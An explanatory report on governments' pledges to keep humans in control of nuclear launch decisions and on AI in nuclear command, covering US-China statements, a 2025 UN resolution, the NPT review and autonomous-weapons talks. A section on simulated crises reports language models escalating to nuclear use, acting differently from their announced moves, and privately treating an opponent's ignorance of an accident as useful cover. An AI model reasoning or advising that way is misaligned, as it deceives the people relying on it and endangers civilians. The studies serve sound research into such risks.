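As the treaties limiting American and Russian missiles lapsed, the nuclear powers began making a simpler promise to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. An American government commission on AI had recommended such a pledge in January 2021. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have since made some version of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and so have India and Pakistan. The table compares the main statements.

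| Date | Who made the statement | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Warning, advice and orders |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| November 2025 | China, in a white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
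| May 2026 | The Trump administration, in a report for the NPT conference | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning, advice and orders |
| 2026 | Russia, in its report for the same conference | human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons, with no particular step named |
| November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing what Trump and Xi had agreed | no "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | Major military action of any kind |

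### From "informing" to "the decision"

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint pledge on human control in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They promised to keep people involved in actions "critical" to "informing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, as well as in those critical to carrying them out. "Informing" is the most demanding word in the pledge because it covers the warning system, including the satellites, radars, duty officers and emergency conference call that inform the president. However, each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical".

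Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 to a shorter, narrower sentence than the 2022 wording. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. Two months earlier, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had endorsed the 2022 wording at a summit on military AI in South Korea, while China had declined to sign the summit's document. Neither government has explained the narrower wording, but it was probably as much as China would accept.

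China's 2025 white paper calls for people to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording addresses the risk of a weapon acting without orders more than the risk of software misleading a leader.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's phrase could apply equally to a missile or to a commercial model that escapes its developers, because it did not specify a military use.

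The two presidents met again on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted this agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. In the Chinese account, which Thorbecke reported, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

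Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional operations, but it requires less of the human. An officer who presses a key whenever the software recommends it is "involved" without controlling much. Bessent's version would cover launching a nuclear strike, which is certainly a major military operation, but not the software that produces a missile warning, because a warning is not an operation.

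A television interview with the US treasury secretary is also weak evidence of what the two presidents agreed, since a Chinese official could dispute Bessent's account without contradicting any published text. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump had also rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

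The Shenzhen meeting may still lead to something more precise. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Nuclear specialists use that term for a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi seems to apply it to the whole relationship, including trade and drug enforcement, but the plan could include a paragraph on nuclear command.

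### American law and Russian doubts

American policy is more exact than anything the United States has agreed with China. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs a person to select targets and authorise an attack on them, and "on the loop" when the person can only intervene to stop an automated action. An officer with thirty seconds to cancel an automatic launch order would be on the loop. Software that worked this way would therefore violate American policy, though its owner might claim that it satisfied the Lima sentence.

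Congress reached the same result in its defence act for 2025, which protects the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, a description that does not fit an officer who does nothing. But this part of the law covers only carrying out the decision, not the warning and advice that lead to it. It also states American policy using the verb "should" and does not prohibit any particular system.

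The Trump administration kept the policy, including the word "informing", in its May 2026 report. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping its systems controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. A new version could tighten or loosen what keeping a human in the loop requires.

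Russia has been warier of precise language. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. That is true, but states are unlikely to define the terms if they refuse to negotiate about them. In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight of nuclear weapons. Perimeter could probably meet this standard, since officers made its final launch decision.

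### The 1973 agreement

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev made a similarly broad promise on 22 June 1973, when they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Brezhnev had originally wanted each country to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against the other. Kissinger feared that America's allies, and China, would conclude that the United States would not use nuclear weapons to defend them, so he spent about a year making the proposal vaguer. In the final agreement, the two governments made removing the danger of nuclear war an objective of their policies, promised to avoid threats and force that might endanger peace, and agreed to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed possible. The agreement limited no weapons and had no means of verification, and Kissinger thought it only marginally useful.

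The first test of the June agreement came four months later, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 24 October Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without consulting Moscow first. The American reply to Brezhnev cited the agreement as a reason to keep his troops at home, but there is little sign that the agreement restrained either government. Their leaders were in frequent contact during the war and would have been without the agreement.

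The Lima pledge on human control has one advantage over the 1973 agreement because it concerns a particular act. A government would break the pledge if its computer ordered a launch, whereas under the 1973 agreement two governments could argue indefinitely about who had failed to avoid a dangerous situation. The pledge is otherwise weaker, since it appears only in records of a meeting and requires no action in a crisis, while the 1973 agreement was signed and included a duty to consult.

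### Whether the pledge cost anything

Sceptics argue that the nuclear powers promised only what they would have done anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that self-interest makes leaders, especially authoritarian ones, reluctant to hand consequential decisions to anybody. China's "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves the authority to launch nuclear weapons for Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) agrees that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but adds that they have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

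The argument is convincing for the United States and for Xi's China, but less so for Russia, since fear of a decapitating strike led Moscow to build Perimeter. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated nuclear chain of command. Automation may also give a government an advantage in bargaining, which it would give up by promising human control. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because the leader has less chance to back down.

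Supporters value the pledge as a norm and as an opening for more detailed talks. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had urged such a commitment before Lima, called China's agreement "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks in 2026 but added that much work remained. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also considered it an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into their nuclear systems.

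There is some evidence for the norm. The Trump administration changed much of its predecessor's AI policy but repeated the commitment to human control, and India's foreign secretary made a similar commitment in February 2026. A norm can matter inside a government because an officer who objects to a proposed system can cite the president's public statements. There is less evidence of progress toward the more detailed talks that were hoped for. Twenty months after the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not actively discussing how to apply the principle.

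### Software that informs the decision

*AI NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the Lima sentence covers launch authority but not AI elsewhere in the command system. The next table applies three of the statements to five kinds of software, and some of the answers are debatable.

| What the software does | 2022 joint pledge | Lima, 2024 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
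|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Orders a launch unless an officer cancels it | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Unclear, since the officer is arguably involved |
| Turns all the sensor data into one verdict for the president, with nobody in between | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drafts the president's strike options for officers to check | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
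| Searches for a rival's submarines and mobile missiles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row is the hypothetical system from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The United States, the United Kingdom and France have promised not to build it, but the United States and China have made no such promise to each other.

Keeping officers in the third row would not necessarily solve the problem. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that decision-support software leaves people with formal authority, but that time pressure, limited attention and the software's opacity sideline them in practice. Nuclear early warning is one of their two examples because time is inherently short. They want to extend "meaningful human control", a standard that lawyers developed for autonomous weapons, to software that only advises. Saltini and Pan made a related argument in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*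 (2024), within three weeks of the Lima meeting.

A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) names three factors that determine the risk of a particular use of AI: the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The statements on human control address only the first. A government could abide by them and still send all its warning data through one program, or build software that makes a rival's submarines easier to sink.

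There is also a reasonable case for AI decision support. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares it with what a president has now, a few minutes and a short list of prepared strikes. A program could estimate the military effect and civilian harm of an option tailored to the situation. The essay concedes that a president with this help might still make a worse decision than one with many human advisers and several hours. The comparison is fair, and a strict ban on AI advice would leave the president with the present arrangement, which few people like. The strength of the case depends on how good the AI's advice is.

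### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have begun to test this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play leaders in invented nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, and the games totaled 329 turns.

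Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the numbers he used to rank them. To simulate accidents and unauthorised attacks, his program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the player whose action had changed.

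The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each model has 14 results, because a game against its own copy counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Level of tactical nuclear use | Level of strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
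| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne ranked threatening to destroy the enemy's homeland above using a smaller nuclear weapon, so a model that went straight to the threat also passed the tactical level without firing anything. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two games. The accident rule turned a final nuclear warning into all-out war in one and an expanded nuclear campaign into all-out war in the other. GPT-5.2 had hardly been cautious in choosing those actions, but Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

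Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a time limit. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where nuclear signals begin at 125, tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack near the deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may become dangerous under it, so testers have to try both. This matters for using such models in missile warning, because a president facing a warning always has a deadline.

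No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks that Payne could follow up. If a model that behaved this way drafted a president's options, it might leave out the concession that would end the crisis, and the president might not notice the omission.

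The accidents in the games are relevant to the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of the games. In several, the model whose action the accident had changed wrote privately that its opponent's ignorance of the accident could be useful, for instance as cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. Human leaders might also see an advantage in letting a rival mistake an accident for a show of resolve.

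Payne's experiment is limited as evidence about real advice. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, rather than advising a person who could ignore them. Each game had a winner, so a concession that would prevent a war could look like losing. No humans played the same games for comparison. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the apparent effect of time pressure. The experiment included only 21 games, played by models that their developers have since surpassed.

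Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put older models in charge of invented countries named after colours. One of them, GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow human preferences, ordered a full nuclear attack with the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world." Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

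These studies are a good reason to keep general-purpose language models away from nuclear advice for now. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports that many experts consider such models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" even for analysing the intelligence behind a nuclear decision. The results are much weaker evidence about narrower software that proposes no strategy, such as a program that classifies radar tracks.

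### Giving the pledge practical content

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, contains the most detailed recent proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it, and both took part in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes what each of them wants.

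Sisson would extend human control to cyberattacks by allowing only people to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. The Lima sentence does not cover this danger. Compliance would be only partly verifiable, because a country can detect an intruder in its own network but could not see whether a person had approved the intrusion. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would be easier to verify, though intelligence agencies on both sides would resist it.

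Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the phrase for different degrees of automation. Russia's objection to the phrase suggests that Washington and Beijing would have to define it without Moscow at first.

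Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, because its foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. The United States divides responsibility among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

Other proposals, including the call for operational safeguards in *Arms Control Today*, share the aim but are less specific. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) want governments to specify how much human control they require and to limit the type and extent of AI in nuclear systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* favours limits that countries impose on themselves, because limits agreed between countries would be very hard to verify.

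A definition precise enough to guide an engineer would have to settle at least these questions:

- Does an officer's silence ever count as a decision?
- Do the duty officers who assess a warning need to exercise human control too, or only the leader?
- Must those people see some evidence that has not passed through the AI?
- How much time must they have before the software's recommendation takes effect?
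- Can a leader make the decision in advance, by switching on a system that will retaliate later?

The first question is the easiest to settle. American law already requires positive human action, and orders that take effect by default have no obvious use in a Chinese system that reserves the launch decision for one man. The two governments could add a sentence saying that no nuclear launch order takes effect unless a person acts to approve it. This would rule out an order that takes effect unless someone vetoes it within thirty seconds, and it would reveal nothing about either command system.

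The question about evidence matters more for safety. It would also be harder to settle, because a rival could not confirm that officers had a separate sensor feed or looked at it. The question about advance decisions is the most awkward one for Russia because of Perimeter, which gives the United States and China another reason to begin without Russia. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

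## The 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

The American and Chinese pledge on human control covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states. The 184 UN members without nuclear weapons take no part in talks between those two countries, although fallout and famine from a nuclear war would reach many of them. In 2025 a group of them took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. On 1 December the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, though no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

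### What the resolution asks for

Mexico led the drafting of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and began consultations in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it in submitting the text, which has four operative paragraphs.

| Verb | What the paragraph says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | People must keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | What counts as control or oversight |
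| Urges | Nuclear-weapon states should publish policies saying that such systems will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use | How much each government discloses about putting its policy into practice |
| Stresses | States urgently need common understandings and confidence-building measures | Which of the existing disarmament bodies should act, and when |
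| Decides | The subject goes on the provisional agenda for the session that opens in September 2026 | Whether anyone proposes a new text |

Despite the word "demands", no government has a legal duty to comply. The Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

The demand is much broader than the Lima sentence, because it covers the whole command system, including the software that assesses a missile warning. It is also vaguer about what people must do. A government could have one officer watch the output of an automated warning system and call that oversight.

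"Initiate" is a better word than Bessent's "involved", because software that issues a launch order unless an officer cancels it has still initiated that order. A state that followed the second paragraph could not build such a system. But the paragraph also has a loophole, because "nuclear-weapon States" in treaty language means the five that tested a weapon before 1967. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that it does not address them.

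### The vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six nuclear-armed states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the remaining nuclear-armed states, abstained.

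Russia explained its vote at a meeting of the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. Its delegate said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion because it touches on extremely sensitive matters (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, transcript, 2025). He also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and he objected to separating AI from the wider nuclear balance.

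The other objections appear in Mennesson and Harjani (2026), *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow, because AI creates nuclear risks outside command systems as well. It also said the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose about them.

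Pakistan's objection to the resolution's scope has merit. The resolution does not cover submarine-detection software, which could do more to start a nuclear war than many programs inside a command post. The Western complaint about benefits is also partly correct. The text does mention opportunities, but only for verifying disarmament, and it omits the case for a program that spots a faulty sensor.

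That complaint does not fully explain the three votes against. Australia also wanted more about AI's benefits but voted for the resolution. Japan abstained over the same question of balance, according to its statement in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Britain and France voted no even though the preamble quotes their own promise to keep people involved in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, concludes that the major nuclear states wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. Mennesson and Harjani also think these states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This seems right, because other states will quote a demand back to a government that voted for it.

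Opponents objected mainly to outside interest in nuclear command, and less to UN discussion of military AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States voted against it, after supporting a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology."

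Mexico tried to make its text easy to accept, assuring the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and set up no new body. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition and that the nuclear states had still not supported it. The concessions won support elsewhere. Switzerland praised the sponsors for making the text more balanced but complained that it still lacked detail on what human control means for nuclear weapons and how the follow-up would work. The Swiss also thought one passage confused the dangers of AI with those of computers in general. Malfunction and intrusion can affect any digital system, as when a chip failed at NORAD in 1980.

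### What followed

The broader resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Resolution 80/23 only secured a place on the agenda, which allows states to propose another text but does not require them to. It is unclear whether the First Committee took any new decision on the subject in autumn 2026.

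States that reject nuclear weapons repeated the demand on 4 December 2026 at a conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty has 75 parties and has been in force since 2021. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had still influenced them, pointing out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened its compensation law. Even if the conference prompted these steps, they concern tests that ended decades ago, and a government can make amends for those without changing how it commands its weapons today.

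### The bargain of 1968

States without nuclear weapons have won binding terms from the superpowers before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) began with an Irish proposal at the United Nations in 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement to stop the weapons spreading. Washington and Moscow both had reason to want one, because every new nuclear state would make a war that drew them in more likely. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. An American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany held up the talks for years. Once Washington dropped the plan, the two governments could work on a common text, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva.

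Those drafts asked other countries to give up nuclear weapons permanently and offered them little in return. Disarmament by the superpowers appeared only in the preamble. Over the next few months, the other delegations, including Mexico's, pressed for and obtained a separate article obliging every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. They also secured stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear energy and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, ten years after the Irish proposal but less than a year after the joint drafts.

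The parties can check only part of this bargain. International inspectors visit the nuclear plants of states that have renounced the weapons, but the promise to negotiate disarmament has neither inspectors nor a deadline. InDepthNews (2026) describes the bargain as the core of the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the nuclear powers have not kept their side.

Non-nuclear states could bargain over the NPT in 1968 because some of them, including West Germany, Sweden, Japan and India, had the industry or the scientists to build a bomb, and the treaty would have been worth little to the superpowers without such countries. Mexico and its partners have nothing comparable to offer on AI. They have no nuclear command systems, so a promise to keep AI out of them would require no sacrifice and have no value. The NPT mainly restricted countries other than the superpowers,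 while a rule on AI in nuclear command would restrict only the nine states that have such systems.

A few American allies have more influence because they host part of the warning network. Australia has a ground station that relays data from American infrared satellites, and Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, has an American warning radar. Canada helps run NORAD. These governments could ask that officers see the sensor data directly as well as the AI's assessment of it. They would probably ask in private and not press very hard, since they rely on American protection.

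The nuclear states have one interest that resembles the superpowers' interest in 1968. Each would be safer if the other eight kept people in control, since it could be the victim of a rival's false alarm. A government might therefore accept a rule for itself to bind the rest, especially if it did not want to automate its own launch decisions. For instance, ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, and India would gain if Pakistan and China also chose not to. But no state could check whether the others were complying, whereas inspectors could check much of what the NPT required of the non-nuclear states.

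### The failed review conference of 2026

The NPT's parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that the 2026 conference in New York ended without agreement after four weeks, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Đỗ Hùng Việt, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

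Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure, which AI did not cause, mainly to the conflict over Iran. The delegates could not agree on a paragraph saying that Iran had broken its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. Việt then proposed a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

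The delegates had already removed AI from the document by then. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. If so, the other four recognised nuclear powers could apparently agree on some wording. China had not objected, and the United States, Britain and France had been prepared to accept it only months after voting against Mexico's resolution in December 2025. Different wording may have made this easier, or they may have been more comfortable with a document that the nuclear states had helped to write.

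The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* reports that the five together forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. Many governments regard such negotiations as what they were promised in the 1968 bargain. They may therefore distrust a separate deal on AI that makes nuclear arsenals safer to keep. To reassure them, Mexico's resolution states that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament.

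The conference led the American and Russian governments to put statements on human control in writing, in reports prepared for it in 2026. The statements are brief and nobody can verify them, but outsiders get most of what they know about official policy on AI in nuclear command from such documents.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried for much longer to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, decided to discuss these weapons. They held their first meeting of experts in May 2014 and approved eleven general principles in 2019. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

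The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as softened. Seven countries, including Mexico, Austria and Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, and most states supported work towards a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

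The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A state can also use the rule to delay ordinary business. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation held up the adoption of the agenda, and the experts had to continue informally. Delegates who expect a veto weaken their proposals in advance, and a state that prefers no rules can prevent them by waiting.

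Governments also spent years disagreeing about what an autonomous weapon was. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that operate without human intervention throughout a mission and cannot be switched off. Almost no military would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would exempt nearly every real system. The Pentagon's definition is much broader and includes weapons that a human operator can override. A government that accepts a definition has largely decided which of its own weapons the rules will cover.

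Human control may in one respect be easier to define for nuclear weapons than for autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons range from missile defences on ships to cheap drones, and dozens of countries make or buy them. Only nine states would have to agree on what counts as a nuclear launch order, and none of them has publicly claimed a right to let software issue one. But they would argue over definitions again once the talks turned to warning software, because all nine may want AI there. The new accord is unlikely to settle that argument, since the convention deals with conventional arms, and a program that assesses a missile warning is not a weapon.

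Some countries have avoided the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. In October 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced only limited restrictions on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban. They signed it fourteen months later, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty still had an effect because many of its members had landmines to destroy, though several have recently moved to leave it. A treaty on nuclear command would not change any command system if none of the nine nuclear-armed states joined it.

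### A forum for all states or for a few

The table compares the places where governments have dealt with these questions.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 | Majority vote | A demand for human control that no nuclear-armed state supported |
| NPT review conference | About 190, including five with nuclear weapons | Consensus | Nothing agreed on AI in 2026 |
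| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | Consensus | Two more years to draft rules on autonomous weapons |
| United States and China | 2 | Mutual agreement | The Lima sentence and a promised incident channel |

Majority voting let the Assembly act within five months of Mexico's first consultations, but it left out the states whose conduct the Assembly wanted to change. A consensus process includes those states but lets any one of them block a decision.

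A rough calculation shows how much harder consensus becomes as a forum grows. Suppose that each nuclear-armed state has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given text and decides independently. Two such states would both accept it 64 per cent of the time (0.8² = 0.64), five would do so 33 per cent of the time and all nine only 13 per cent. Including states without nuclear weapons also makes agreement harder. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting, all 184 would do so only 16 per cent of the time. In reality governments follow their allies and copy one another, which improves these odds. But a disagreement about another issue can block a whole document, as the dispute over Iran did.

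Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Officers cannot discuss how they would confirm a missile warning in front of 193 delegations, and Russia is right that the states that own these systems have to work out the details. Most of the successful Cold War agreements began with talks among a few such states. For example, the Assembly's 1963 call to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit followed a private understanding between Washington and Moscow, but no such understanding preceded Mexico's resolution.

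Russia's argument is less persuasive because the nuclear states are not holding the talks it prefers. Any small group would also leave out important states. The five recognised nuclear powers do not include India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other's territory in minutes, and a group of all nine would require Israel and North Korea to negotiate together.

Supporters of a universal forum argue that everyone has a right to be heard about a danger that threatens everyone. Australia's delegate made a more practical argument, telling the committee that the resolution sent "an important demand signal" and showed that other countries still expected openness about nuclear doctrine. The Assembly can also keep a subject under discussion when relations between the great powers are too poor for private talks. It cannot supply the engineering detail, and pushing for that detail too soon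 might encourage the nuclear states to defend their secrecy together.

The better course is probably to negotiate in a small group and use the Assembly to press for results and spread them. Washington and Beijing could start with the rule that a launch order needs a person's active approval, invite the other nuclear states to adopt it, and then ask the Assembly to endorse it, as it did with the ban on weapons in orbit. China, India and Pakistan abstained in 2025 and may be open to persuasion. Meanwhile, Mexico and its partners could use the agenda item to publish a yearly list of which nuclear-armed states have issued a policy on human control, what each policy covers and which states have said nothing.

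## Which lessons carry over to AI, and whether diplomacy must lag

The UN General Assembly called for human control of nuclear command before any government had said publicly which command tasks it gives to AI. Most Cold War agreements came much later in the life of the technology they covered. The lag in the table is the time from a technology's first test or deployment to the signing of the first agreement that limited it. The hotline and the 1971 agreement are counted as the first to address a technology's dangers.

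| Agreement | Danger both sides saw | What it limited | How each side checked | Lag | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A crisis moving faster than diplomatic messages | Nothing; it opened a line | Hourly test messages | 6 years | Yes |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Fallout, and more countries with the bomb | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Remote sensors | 18 years | Yes |
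| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | An arms race in space | Nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | Barely, by radar | None | So far |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | War by accident | Nothing; it required reports of warning faults | They mostly could not | 11 years | On paper |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | A captain starting a fight | Harassment by ships and aircraft | Both crews were present | Not a new technology | Yes |
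| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences that would spur the other side to add warheads | Missile defences | Satellites | 11 years | 30 years |
| Limits on long-range missiles, from 1972 | Ever larger arsenals | Launchers, and later warheads | Satellites, and later inspectors | 15 years | Until 2026, with gaps |
| Limits on MIRVs | A first strike on missile silos | Nothing in force before START I | Flight tests, until these were complete | 23 years | The ban signed in 1993 never took effect |
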